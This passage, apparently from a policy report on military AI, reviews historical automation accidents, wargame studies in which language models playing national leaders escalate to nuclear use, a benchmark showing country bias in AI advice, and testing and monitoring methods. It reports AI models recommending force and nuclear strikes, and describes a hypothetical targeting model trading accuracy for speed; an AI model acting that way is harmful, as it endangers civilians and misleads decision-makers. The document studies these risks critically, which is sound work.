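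A pilot with a working link might have steered around the building or diverted the drone, but pilots also crash drones. It is safer to say that these three people would have lived if the operators had not sent an explosive drone to a petrol station beside homes. Even a hit on the propane tanks could have killed people nearby. There is no public evidence that the drones coordinated with one another, so interaction can't be assessed.

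### What people contributed

| Case | Environment | Timing | Interaction | Change most likely to have helped | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False warning, 1983 | Sunlight on clouds | High tension | Little | A second satellite view | High for the alarm, low for a war |
| Iran Air 655 | Ship beside an airway | Gun battle, expected attack | Between people, not AI systems | Altitude trend on the main screens | About even |
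| Tornado, 2003 | Many friendly aircraft, few missiles | Battery in use before its communications arrived | Failed identification signals | Holding fire briefly | Fairly high |
| Market crash, 2010 | Few buyers | A huge sale in 20 minutes | Programs reacting to one another | A minimum price | Moderate |
| Minab, 2026 | School on former military land | Rushed target checks | Unconnected databases | A corrected database | Fairly high, if the officials are right |
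| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Petrol station beside homes | No contact after launch | Unknown | A different target | High |

People helped cause all the fatal accidents, often long before anyone fired. Trainers taught Patriot crews to trust the software, and planners chose the petrol station. People also came close to preventing two of the disasters. The captain of the *Vincennes* held fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no electronic signals from a fighter, and the analyst in 2019 noticed that the building in Minab had changed.

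Petrov and the captain each doubted an alarm because of evidence that did not depend on it. Petrov considered how many missiles a real attack would involve, and the captain looked for signals that a fighter might have given off. The captain lost that advantage when his crew gave him a false report and he had less than a minute to judge it. The analyst had independent evidence and plenty of time, but the warning went into a system that the people preparing targets did not use. An assessor who finds a human check in a procedure should therefore ask where the person gets their information and what happens after they object.

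### A biased and mostly older sample

Accidents that become public are not typical. Armed forces have to explain a destroyed airliner, but they can keep quiet about a false alarm that a sergeant dismissed. Suppose automated systems make 100 serious errors, people catch 95 of them, and only the five that kill someone become public. Someone who studied only those five would conclude that human checks always fail. Famous cases in which a person caught the error, such as Petrov's, create the opposite impression.

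The sample also leaves out most of the cases in which holding fire was the mistake. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the ship never fired back. The US Navy then clarified its rules so that captains knew they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Those rules applied when the *Vincennes* fired on the airliner a year later. A stricter rule might have saved Flight 655 but led to the loss of another ship, so we cannot determine from these cases how long crews should wait.

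Past accidents also cannot provide general accident rates. Researchers can compare the Patriot errors with a count of friendly flights, but nobody has published how many Russian drones selected their own targets without killing a civilian.

The other limit is that Oko, Aegis, Patriot and the selling program mostly followed rules written by engineers. The lessons about rare targets, missing links and excessive trust should still apply to trained models, because those lessons don't depend on how the software reaches its answer. Distribution shift is harder to study from these cases, although Patriot had a similar problem, since its criteria were poorly suited to the war in which the army used them.

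Trained models would also make such accidents harder to investigate. The British inquiry could examine Patriot's criteria and conclude that they were too broad. If a trained model had mistaken the Tornado for a missile, investigators could have reproduced the mistake by replaying the radar data without learning which feature of the flight had caused it. But a model trained on thousands of flights might have recognised Flight 655's steady climb as an airliner's. Aegis did not identify types of aircraft, a task Crowe described as a matter for human judgement.

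## Do AI models escalate simulated crises?

There is no known case of two governments going to war on the advice of AI, so researchers study simulated crises. They give language models the role of a government or its adviser and count how often the models choose force. In the best-known experiment, nearly every game involved the use of nuclear weapons, by the researcher's count. Researchers disagree about whether the models or the rules of the games were responsible.

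Wargame players have traditionally been people. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a study from the American research organisation RAND Corporation, used a wargame to examine automated forces. It recommended evaluating the escalatory potential of new systems and new ways of operating them, and playing more scenarios. Later researchers let software make the decisions in wargames.

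### How a simulated crisis works

A simulation needs players, a set of permitted moves, a rule for taking turns and a way of scoring what happens. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, set up one of the first for language models. They invented eight nations with short histories and partly conflicting aims, and had copies of one model play all eight. A game lasted 14 turns, each standing for a day:

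1. Each nation's model reads a summary of events so far.
2. It writes up to 250 words of private reasoning.
3. It picks up to three of 27 actions, which range from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and can also send messages.
4. The moves take effect together, and another language model describes the consequences.

Rivera and colleagues sorted the actions into six classes, numbered 1 to 6, and gave class x a score of 2ˣ − 4.

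| Class of action | Score |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Status quo | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

A nation that postures twice and de-escalates once in a day scores 4 + 4 − 2 = 6. The game's score for that day is the average of the eight nations' scores.

They ran 150 games, ten for each combination of five models and three starting points: a calm world, the aftermath of an invasion and the aftermath of a cyberattack. These are the averages for the calm start. GPT-4-Base is GPT-4 before it was trained to follow instructions and avoid harm.

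| Model | Escalation score | Violent actions per game | Nuclear actions per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 11.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 16.3 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 4.4 | 6.0 | 0.4 |

The score is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, and an official choosing between these models would do better to look at how often each one took each type of action. Fifteen acts of posturing count as much as one nuclear action, so GPT-3.5, which took many more actions overall, scored higher than GPT-4-Base even though GPT-4-Base took 17 times as many nuclear actions. Llama 2 Chat had the lowest score but sometimes used nuclear weapons, while GPT-4 scored more than twice as high but took no violent actions.

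No model de-escalated to a statistically significant degree. Average escalation scores were higher at the end than at the start for every model and starting scenario, though most of these increases could be due to chance. GPT-3.5's score rose from 10.2 to 26.0, an increase of 156 percent (the paper's figure of 256 percent is the final score as a percentage of the initial one). In some games the score rose by more than half in one turn. All the models also kept building up their armed forces, although they could have chosen to disarm, which brought benefits such as political stability.

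### Do people escalate less?

Rivera and colleagues did not include human players in their study. They note that people in similar games tend to be more cautious, but a fair comparison requires people and models to play the same game.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o with 214 national security experts in a crisis simulation. The experts played in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait, where small Chinese militia vessels faced an American carrier group. In the first move, the team set rules for opening fire and for using a new AI weapon. The president then used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfired, killing Chinese crew members. In the second move, the team planned a response to China's reaction. The models played the same game separately, with one model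 writing the discussion for a whole team. Each set-up ran 80 times.

The game offered 21 actions. GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the experts in how often it chose 16 of them, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 therefore matched the experts on the most actions, but it was also more likely than the other two models to fire at Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon work fully automatically. A high overall match can hide a difference in the few actions that could start a war.

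The experts were not especially peaceful either. The table shows how often teams were aggressive in the second move, depending on what they had done in the first.

| Players | After an aggressive first move | After a de-escalatory first move |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

The experts who began with restraint were the most likely to keep to it, although the margins of error for the experts and GPT-4 overlap. GPT-4 looks only slightly more aggressive than the experts, and possibly no more aggressive. The 73 percent figure would look alarming without the human row for comparison.

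Lamparth and colleagues told some teams of experts that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not. They also varied what they told teams about the crew's training. Neither fact had a significant effect on the experts' choices, but China's posture did. An assessment can therefore give a commander the right facts about a weapon without changing the decision.

The models also imitated people badly. Their choices did not change significantly when the researchers described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath. The simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed with one another, even when told to argue. An army that used such a team to predict how a particular group of leaders would behave would mostly learn how the model behaves.

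### Nuclear threats and nuclear use

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) has received the most press attention. Payne, of King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself.

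In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from a ladder of 30 options. Payne gave each option a value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population, but the models saw only the descriptions.

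Accounts of the results often quote a figure of 95 percent, which can refer to two different things.

| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| At least one side signalled with nuclear weapons (125 or higher) | 100% of games |
| Both sides did | 95% |
| At least one side reached "tactical use" (450 or higher) | 95% |
| At least one side reached "strategic threat" (850 or higher) | 76% |
| A side reached full strategic nuclear war (1,000) | Three times in all |

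Signalling can be as little as announcing that nuclear weapons are "under consideration", while tactical use means firing one at a military target. In Payne's study, at least one side signalled in every game, and the figure for tactical use was 95 percent. King's College London's own announcement, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, reports the tactical figure correctly, but *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) wrongly gives 95 percent as the share of games in which at least one side signalled.

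Payne's category of tactical use includes every move valued at 450 or higher, but the moves at 850 and 950 are threats to destroy cities, not attacks, so a side that went straight from conventional fighting to such a threat would count as having used a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three cases in which a side made a strategic threat before anyone had fired a nuclear weapon. If nobody fired one later in those games, the share of games with actual nuclear use would be lower than 95 percent. It would still be very high compared with the record since 1945, in which no government has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis between great powers.

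Claude reached 450 or higher in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Claude never chose full nuclear war, and Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times by accident. Under Payne's rules, any move at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming a move one to three steps higher, and only the side that made it would know this was unintended. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other. The strikes were three steps below the top of the ladder, so one accident could turn them into an attack on the enemy's capital.

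The models never used any of the eight options for making concessions. The mildest move any of them chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7 percent of moves. Opponents de-escalated after only about a quarter of nuclear moves.

### What a deadline changes

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the models were told about. Half of these 12 games ended well before the deadline because one side had already won. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two groups.

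| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Median of its highest move per game | 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) | 900 (between a threat to cities and a final warning) |
| Games in which it reached 450 or higher | 17% | 100% |
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

In one game, GPT-5.2 was told that its opponent's goal was to overthrow its government by turn 20. In turn 18, it made a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional attack. Gemini, playing the opponent, treated this as part of a pattern of bluffing and predicted another conventional move. In turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose multiple nuclear strikes, "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident escalated them to full nuclear war.

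Payne concludes that a model which looks safe without a deadline may be dangerous with one, and that evaluators should test both conditions. That advice is sound, but the experiment doesn't show that time pressure alone changed the models' behavior, as Payne partly acknowledges. The games with deadlines also had different stories from the games without them. In one, both leaders read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they read that "all options must be considered". A model that follows instructions might escalate after reading those sentences even without a deadline.

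A third deadline game avoids this difficulty, because the two sides were competing for mineral deposits and nobody's survival was at stake. Whoever held more territory after turn 15 would win everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", fired a tactical nuclear weapon and won. The deadline added pressure, but it also removed the consequences, since the game ended before the other side could retaliate. After a real deadline, such as the expiry of an ultimatum, both countries still exist. To separate the two effects, a researcher could announce a deadline for the dispute but keep the game running for ten more turns.

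The opponent also mattered. Payne ran three different pairs of models through the same scenario, in which allies were watching to see whether a leader would back down.

| Players | Highest move | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 850 | 16 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 575 | 19 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 125 | 40 turns |

In this crisis, the game between GPT-5.2 and Claude led to a nuclear attack on a military base, but someone who tested GPT-5.2 only against itself would have concluded that it was safe. This resembles the example of the patrol boats in the strait, where side A's restraint could not stop an exchange that side B kept escalating. Each row is a single game, so chance could explain part of the difference.

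### Does the escalation come from the model or the game?

Payne's rules reward escalation. In each turn, the side that escalates further gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a lead of five points wins the game. A side that makes a concession while its opponent attacks therefore loses ground. Threats against cities count for less until one side has fired a nuclear weapon. If both sides launch a full nuclear attack in the same turn, the game ends in mutual destruction, but a side that launches alone can win. The models did not know the formula, but they could see from the results of earlier turns which moves had worked.

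In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had two AI players lead nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. Both researchers work at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which helps to design American nuclear weapons. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In a third version, the researchers instructed that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

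This suggests that the goal caused the escalation, not the model. But the test had only a few runs of each version. If a version had three runs and all of them ended peacefully, the true rate of nuclear war could be as high as 63 percent, because at that rate three peaceful games in a row would occur 5 percent of the time (0.37³). League and Dawson do not name the models, and their game differed from Payne's in both the goals and the form of the moves. They acknowledge that they can't tell which difference mattered.

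Panda and Reddie attribute the escalation to the models' training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely appear in the texts that developers use to train models. Rivera and colleagues had suggested a similar cause. This explanation is plausible, but none of these researchers tested it, for example by training the same model on a different selection of texts.

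The existing results point to both the model and the game. Rivera and colleagues kept the rules the same, and the number of nuclear actions per game ranged from none for GPT-4 to about 20 for GPT-4-Base, so the model and its training clearly matter. League and Dawson changed the goal and got a different outcome, so the game probably matters too. They propose a few hundred runs with a single version of one model, varying only two things:

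| | Players set their own goals | The game sets the goals |
|---|---|---|
| Free moves | Peaceful in League and Dawson's few runs | Nuclear use in their few runs |
| Moves from a list | To be tested | Closest to Payne's games |

Payne's games fit the last cell only roughly, because Payne told the leaders the stakes and sometimes the rule for winning, but did not give them an explicit aim in every scenario. The experiment would take few resources, and without it readers probably cannot interpret the earlier figures properly. Running Payne's games a thousand times would not help, because the same rules would bias every game in the same direction.

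Small changes in wording can have large and unexpected effects. In the Taiwan game, the researchers compared teams with and without three priorities from the president: protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Adding the priorities made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels. It made GPT-4 less likely to hold fire, without making any other action more common. The models may have given more weight to the first two priorities on the list. A ministry could not assume that adding "avoid escalation" to its instructions would make a model more careful.

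A model may also repeat history instead of responding to the current crisis. In some of League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. If models do the same in a nuclear crisis, their choices will depend partly on which past crisis the description resembles.

The models in these simulations have nothing to lose from a nuclear war, except perhaps the game. Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real consequences, although the actions had none. Human wargames have the same weakness to a lesser degree. League and Dawson point out that games give people a bias towards action that real life does not, so the experts in the Taiwan game may have been more aggressive than they would be in office. Comparing a model with them can show whether it is more aggressive than people in a game, but not how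 either would behave in a real crisis.

Payne's 21 games are too few to estimate rates precisely, and newer models have since replaced all three that he tested. His figures are for those versions playing under his game's rules, and a government should not assume they hold for the model it is thinking of buying.

### Playing a leader and advising one

A language model is much more likely to advise people about nuclear war than to decide on it, and no one in this debate proposes letting it decide. An assessor therefore needs to know what the model recommends and how often people follow its advice.

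*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested what seven AI models recommend in 400 short scenarios, 100 of them about escalation. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, and Scale AI, a company that works on military AI for the US government. Each scenario offered two or three responses. In one scenario, a country has declared a border treaty void, and its neighbour considers the matter settled. The country can accept its neighbour's position or rush troops into the disputed area. When there are three options, the middle one is a threat, a show of force or a cyber operation.

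The researchers then swapped the names of the countries, which produced 66,473 questions. If a model advises one country to send troops and another to wait in otherwise identical circumstances, the country's name must have caused the difference. On questions about escalation, Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more forceful responses than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All seven models showed some bias between countries. They often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain, so an American official might get more aggressive advice than a Chinese official who asked the same question.

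The benchmark has many questions, but they are variations on 400 stories, so the evidence is narrower than it looks. Jensen and colleagues stress that the benchmark has no human baseline and no correct answers, and they suggest giving the same scenarios to foreign-policy professionals. Until someone does, the results can rank the models but can't show that any of them is too aggressive. Each question also stands alone, so the benchmark wouldn't detect a model that gives moderate advice at first and becomes reckless after ten rounds of provocation, as GPT-5.2 did in some of Payne's games.

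A model's effect on escalation depends on how officials respond to its advice, which even a perfect record of that advice would not show. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 100 crises a model recommends force 20 times when officials would have held back, and restraint ten times when they would have used force. If officials follow such advice 60 percent of the time, the model causes 12 additional uses of force and prevents six. If they follow only the calls for restraint, at the same rate, it prevents six and causes none. The study in which a robot reversed most people's judgements about targets suggests that officials might follow such advice often, but its participants were not leaders in a crisis. European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experimental wargames on this question, and argues that changes in information, confidence and timelines may matter more than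 fully autonomous weapons.

AI can also influence a crisis without giving anyone advice. In early 2023, CSIS ran crisis games with experienced human players and varied what they knew about a rival's AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* concludes that gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms make escalation more likely, but only once a conflict has passed a certain point. If that is right, governments could lower the risk by sharing some information about their systems, ideally before fighting starts.

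A third use of models is as opponents in exercises. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame about a NATO-Russia conflict in the Arctic that tested whether an AI-powered adversary could pursue consistent aims over several turns, keep within limits on escalation and seem realistic to experts. If the model escalates more readily than the Russian government would, officers who train against it may learn to expect an attack and act on that expectation in a real crisis, even though the model itself has no part in real decisions.

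### Which of the three factors do these studies vary?

| Study | Operating environment | Deployment timing | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Not varied | Calm, after an invasion, after a cyberattack | Eight copies of one model |
| Lamparth and colleagues | One setting, the Taiwan Strait | Before and after a fatal accident | None; China follows a script |
| Jensen and colleagues | Names of countries only | One question at a time | None |
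| Payne | Not varied | With and without a deadline, in several kinds of crisis | Different models, and copies of the same one |
| League and Dawson | Not varied | Not varied | AI players on both sides |

The starting scenario made little difference to how much the models escalated in Rivera and colleagues' games. GPT-4's average escalation score was 9.8 from a calm start and 11.8 after either an invasion or a cyberattack, while GPT-3.5 scored lower after a cyberattack (17.8) than from a calm start (20.9). Most of these differences are within the margin of error. People would probably react more strongly to an invasion than these models did. The scores may be similar because the nations had conflicting aims even in the calm version, which gave the models grounds for rivalry from the first day.

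The operating environment receives the least attention. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) comes closest to examining it, with 90 simulated conflicts in three regions. It measures how often GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 chose civilian targets or ones with both civilian and military uses, and how many civilian deaths they accepted. It describes their targeting as "concerning and unpredictable". These measures of civilian harm would be useful in the other games, where a strike on an empty airfield and one on a crowded port can count as the same move.

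The games also don't test whether machines could escalate too fast for people to intervene. A turn takes as long as the model needs, and Payne's deadlines are in turns, not minutes. Rivera's and Payne's games don't test what happens when a sensor is wrong, either. Players are told what the other side did, though they may misjudge its intentions and, in Payne's games, can't tell an accident from a deliberate attack. The crew of the *Vincennes*, by contrast, mistook a climbing airliner for a descending fighter.

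## How well can testing measure these risks?

Crisis games between language models leave out the weapon, its sensors and its crew. An assessor who has to approve a real system can use six main methods, listed here in their usual order.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Environment | Timing | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory benchmark | Software and a fixed set of examples | A score | Only what the examples cover | Each new version | Almost none |
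| Simulation | Software models of the weapon, the place and other systems | Results of many runs | Anything someone has modelled | Long missions, imaginary crises | Many systems, with a guess at the enemy's |
| Field trial | The real weapon on a test range | A count of failures | Conditions on the range | Hours of running, but no real crisis | Friendly systems |
| Adversarial testing | The system and people trying to defeat it | A list of weaknesses | Jamming and decoys | Very little | A stand-in for the enemy |
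| Hazard analysis | A map of the weapon, crew, links and procedures | A list of ways to cause harm | Whatever the analysts think of | The same | The same |
| Monitoring in use | Logs, video and incident reports | Failures that have already happened | Real conditions, where crews can see the result | Updates, long deployments, real crises | Real opponents |

### Benchmarks and simulations

A laboratory benchmark is a set of examples with known answers, such as 10,000 labelled pictures of vehicles. Engineers can often run new software on it within hours and compare the score with the previous version's or with people's. In evaluations by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent, according to War on the Rocks. These 2024 figures are the latest available to the public, so the software may have improved a lot since.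 The figures also combine missed targets with false matches, which an assessor needs to see separately.

The same article says the Pentagon relies on vendor-supplied benchmarks. A vendor can choose favourable examples or keep adjusting a model until it scores well, so buyers learn little from the score. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose that governments agree on shared validation standards, including thresholds for performance when the context changes, while each government tests its own weapons. The radar software that Shaya tested at new sites would fall below almost any such threshold.

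In a simulation, engineers can repeat one mission thousands of times and add fog, a crowd or a jammer, separately or together, so simulation is a good way to find compounding risks. GAO wants the Pentagon's testers to have access to the designers' "digital twins", which are detailed software copies of weapons.

Testers still have to check simulations against reality. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, reports that rivals are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can build accurate, validated models of them. According to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, recent electronic-warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that intelligence agencies had validated. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, argue that no simulation can fully reproduce a battle, partly because it is almost impossible to collect data on every aspect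 of a place where civilians come and go.

### What a clean record proves

In a field trial, crews operate the real weapon. GAO distinguishes three kinds of testing: developmental testing, which gives designers feedback; operational testing, which takes place in realistic conditions; and live-fire testing, which measures how well a system survives attack and destroys targets. The US Air Force, for example, has tested AI models in flight on a modified F-16 fighter with a person supervising, according to Defense Daily's *USAF F-16 VENOM Aircraft To Enter DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements Program*.

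A general formula lies behind the earlier point that 100 clean flights can't reliably exclude a 3 percent error rate. If a weapon fails at a rate p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as the upper bound the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

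| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Failures at that rate in 10,000 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |

If one trial fails, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, and testers need nearly 1,600 trials in total, instead of 1,000, to support the same 0.3 percent limit.

The bound holds only for the conditions that testers sampled. If 990 of the 1,000 flights took place in clear weather and ten in fog, the failure rate in fog could still be as high as 26 percent. (The 3/n rule gives 30 percent, but it is only a rough guide with so few trials.) A million simulated flights without a failure would give a bound of 0.0003 percent, but that bound would apply only to the simulated munition and town.

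The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 1,000 flights consist of 20 at each of 50 sites, and a fault appears on either every flight at a site or none of them. The testers have in effect run only 50 trials, and can rule out only faults that affect more than about 6 percent of sites.

Testing how AI systems interact takes many more trials than testing each system alone. Ten systems form 45 pairs, as do ten capabilities within one weapon. Testing every pair of systems in six environments and at three moments (calm, standoff and open war) would involve 810 combinations. With 1,000 trials per combination and 20 trials a day, this would take about 111 years. Testing larger groups as well would take even longer, because ten systems can form 1,013 different groups of two or more.

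Testers therefore have to choose which pairs of systems to test. They could begin with pairs in which one system acts on the other's output, such as a reconnaissance drone and a munition, and leave out pairs that never exchange data or meet. The choice is further limited by the test ranges, which DOT&E says lack enough airspace for long-range weapons and enough jammers and radars to reproduce the crowded signals of a modern battlefield. The electronic conditions that have caused so much trouble in Ukraine are therefore among the hardest to test.

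### The missing opponent

Testers can't sample an enemy's system in advance, because the enemy keeps its software secret, can update it overnight and may write part of it only after studying the weapon under test. Unlike the weather, an enemy can also choose conditions that make the weapon fail. If a weapon fails in one situation out of 1,000, random trials will include that situation 0.1 percent of the time, but an enemy who has found it can try to create it in every battle.

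*Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) points out that an attacker needs to find only one such weakness, while a defender can block only those it knows about. In an experiment with an odd result that Kwik cites, researchers covered a picture of a cat with a grey texture, and image classifiers labelled it an elephant.

A "red team" can stand in for the enemy by trying to defeat the system with decoys, jamming or false data. It can list the weaknesses it finds but can't give a failure rate. If the team finds nothing in two weeks, the system may be robust, or the team may have lacked time or skill. DOT&E wants more people on its cyber test teams who understand attacks that use AI.

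Captured equipment is better evidence where it exists. The unencrypted minicomputer from Zaporizhzhia showed investigators what the Russian drone was searching for, though the next version may differ. Engineers also use intelligence reports to build imitations of enemy equipment, but the Pentagon doesn't have enough of these imitations. DOT&E says the US Navy still needs a mobile target that accurately imitates a diesel-electric submarine, and the Army has no fighter aircraft of its own to stand in for enemy fighters.

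Assessors can also run the weapon's software against many invented opponents. In the patrol boat example, side A's assessor can vary side B's unknown multiplier. If A's multiplier is 0.9, the exchange dies out only if B's is below 1.11 (1/0.9). The navy can then see what it is assuming about the enemy, and intelligence staff can judge whether that assumption is plausible, although the test does not give a probability of escalation.

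### Hazards between the parts

Several of the failures described earlier involved parts that worked as designed, so testing each part would not have revealed them. Hazard analysis starts from the whole system, including its people. In one well-known method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analysts map who or what controls what. They then consider four ways in which each command could be unsafe. For the command that recalls the loitering munition, the results might include these:

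- The crew doesn't send it, because the video has frozen on an empty street.
- The crew sends it when it does harm, and the armed munition flies home over a refugee camp.
- The crew sends it too late, after the dive has begun.
- The command ends too soon, because the munition resumes its search when the link drops.

This method covers timing and interaction more easily than a field trial does, because analysts can include a crisis or an enemy's response without staging either. But it does not produce probabilities, and analysts can list only the dangers they think of. In the case of the school in Minab, an analysis of the whole targeting process might have revealed that warnings in one database never reached another.

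The analysis also goes out of date if people start using the system for a different purpose. Assaad and Dorsey note that Maven began as software for analysing video and that its operators later used it for targeting.

### Iterative Assessment

Monitoring systems in use is the only method that covers real opponents and crises, but armed forces don't always plan for it. In a GAO survey of officials from ten American military AI projects, three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, and some of these ten were at an early stage, so the survey can't show how common this gap in planning is.

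In a paper published by the Asser Institute in The Hague, Kwik proposes making monitoring part of a continuous assessment, called Iterative Assessment. The proposal starts from two hypothetical cases in which everyone involved has tested carefully and acted in good faith.

In the first scenario, autonomous drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation because the software misreads a pattern on local clothing from a particular angle. Testers had checked typical local clothing, but not from that angle. Several platoons have similar accidents, and each could mistake its own for a one-off malfunction.

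In the second case, a language model helps officers analyse targets. The officers are under pressure and type urgent requests. The model treats the urgency as an instruction to put speed before accuracy. After a month, an outside organisation reports that many of the approved targets were civilians.

Only people's knowledge of the system changed during the month, while the software and its surroundings stayed the same. Most rules that require another review would therefore not apply, because they depend on a modification or a new use. Kwik argues that a change in knowledge should be enough to reopen an approval.

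The proposal has two parts. Iterative Review repeats the legal review throughout a system's life. Reviewers treat each approval as provisional, collect data from the field without waiting for complaints, and can change the conditions of use immediately. Iterative Assessment in Deployment is the faster part, for commanders. They track what their systems do to civilians and change how they use them before the reviewers have finished. The two parts form a loop:

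1. Reviewers approve the drone on the evidence they have and set conditions.
2. Platoons use it and record the results, including harm to civilians. The drone's own log of inputs and outputs helps them.
3. Each platoon reports to its neighbours and to headquarters.
4. Commanders who see a pattern take precautions, even if nobody knows the cause.
5. Reviewers revise the approval, for example by banning the drone from regions where people wear such patterns, and the loop begins again.

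An example with invented numbers shows why the third step matters. Suppose testers expect an error on 0.5 percent of flights, and ten platoons each fly 40 times. Each platoon has an 18 percent chance of at least one error (1 − 0.995⁴⁰), so its commander could reasonably attribute a single error to bad luck. But if all ten platoons report one, there have been ten errors in 400 flights, when testers expected two. If their rate were right, the chance of ten or more errors would be less than 1 in 20,000, so the rate is almost certainly too low.

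Kwik gives three reasonable responses for the fourth step: stop using the drones, fly them only after checking that no local civilians are nearby, or keep them for defence in places without civilians. A commander who checked only for distinctive clothing would be guessing at the cause, because the reports establish only that the victims were local civilians. Kwik would suspend use of the language model at once. Even if engineers found that urgency triggered the problem, Kwik would keep the model out of use pending extensive tests, because it might also react to anger or desperation.

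Much of this already exists in military doctrine, but Kwik acknowledges that armed forces often don't carry it out. After a strike, they tend to check whether it achieved its military aim and give much less attention to civilian harm. Tracking that harm takes staff and surveillance aircraft away from other work. Kwik presents the framework as best practice, not an existing legal duty.

### When the first accident is too many

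Kwik accepts that some first accidents may be unavoidable and focuses on preventing later ones. This makes sense for the drones, because if a hidden fault would cause ten similar accidents, commanders who act after the second prevent the other eight.

Relying on the loop makes much less sense if the first accident could start a war between nuclear powers. Kwik partly allows for this by calling refusal to authorise a system the most effective way to reduce its risk, and by applying the framework only where a reasonable official would go ahead. An assessor should therefore estimate the worst plausible first accident before relying on the loop. If that accident would be intolerable, the options are to reject the system or limit what it can do, for instance by removing its authority to fire without approval. Armed forces can still learn from near misses, such as the Soviet false alarm of 1983,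 but these are rare and someone has to report them.

The loop also has to be fast compared with the rate of use. The American campaign against Iran involved 13,000 strikes in 38 days, according to War on the Rocks, or about 342 a day. Suppose that at this rate, a shared fault in targeting software made 2 percent of strikes wrong. If commanders found the fault after two days, about 14 strikes would already have been wrong. If they found it after a month, as in both of Kwik's cases, the total would be about 205. At that pace, many accidents may happen before anyone has read a report of the first.

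### Too slow, or cut short?

Officials and researchers disagree about whether armed forces need to speed up traditional testing for AI or are simply doing less of it. In January 2026, Hegseth said the Pentagon would now treat barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

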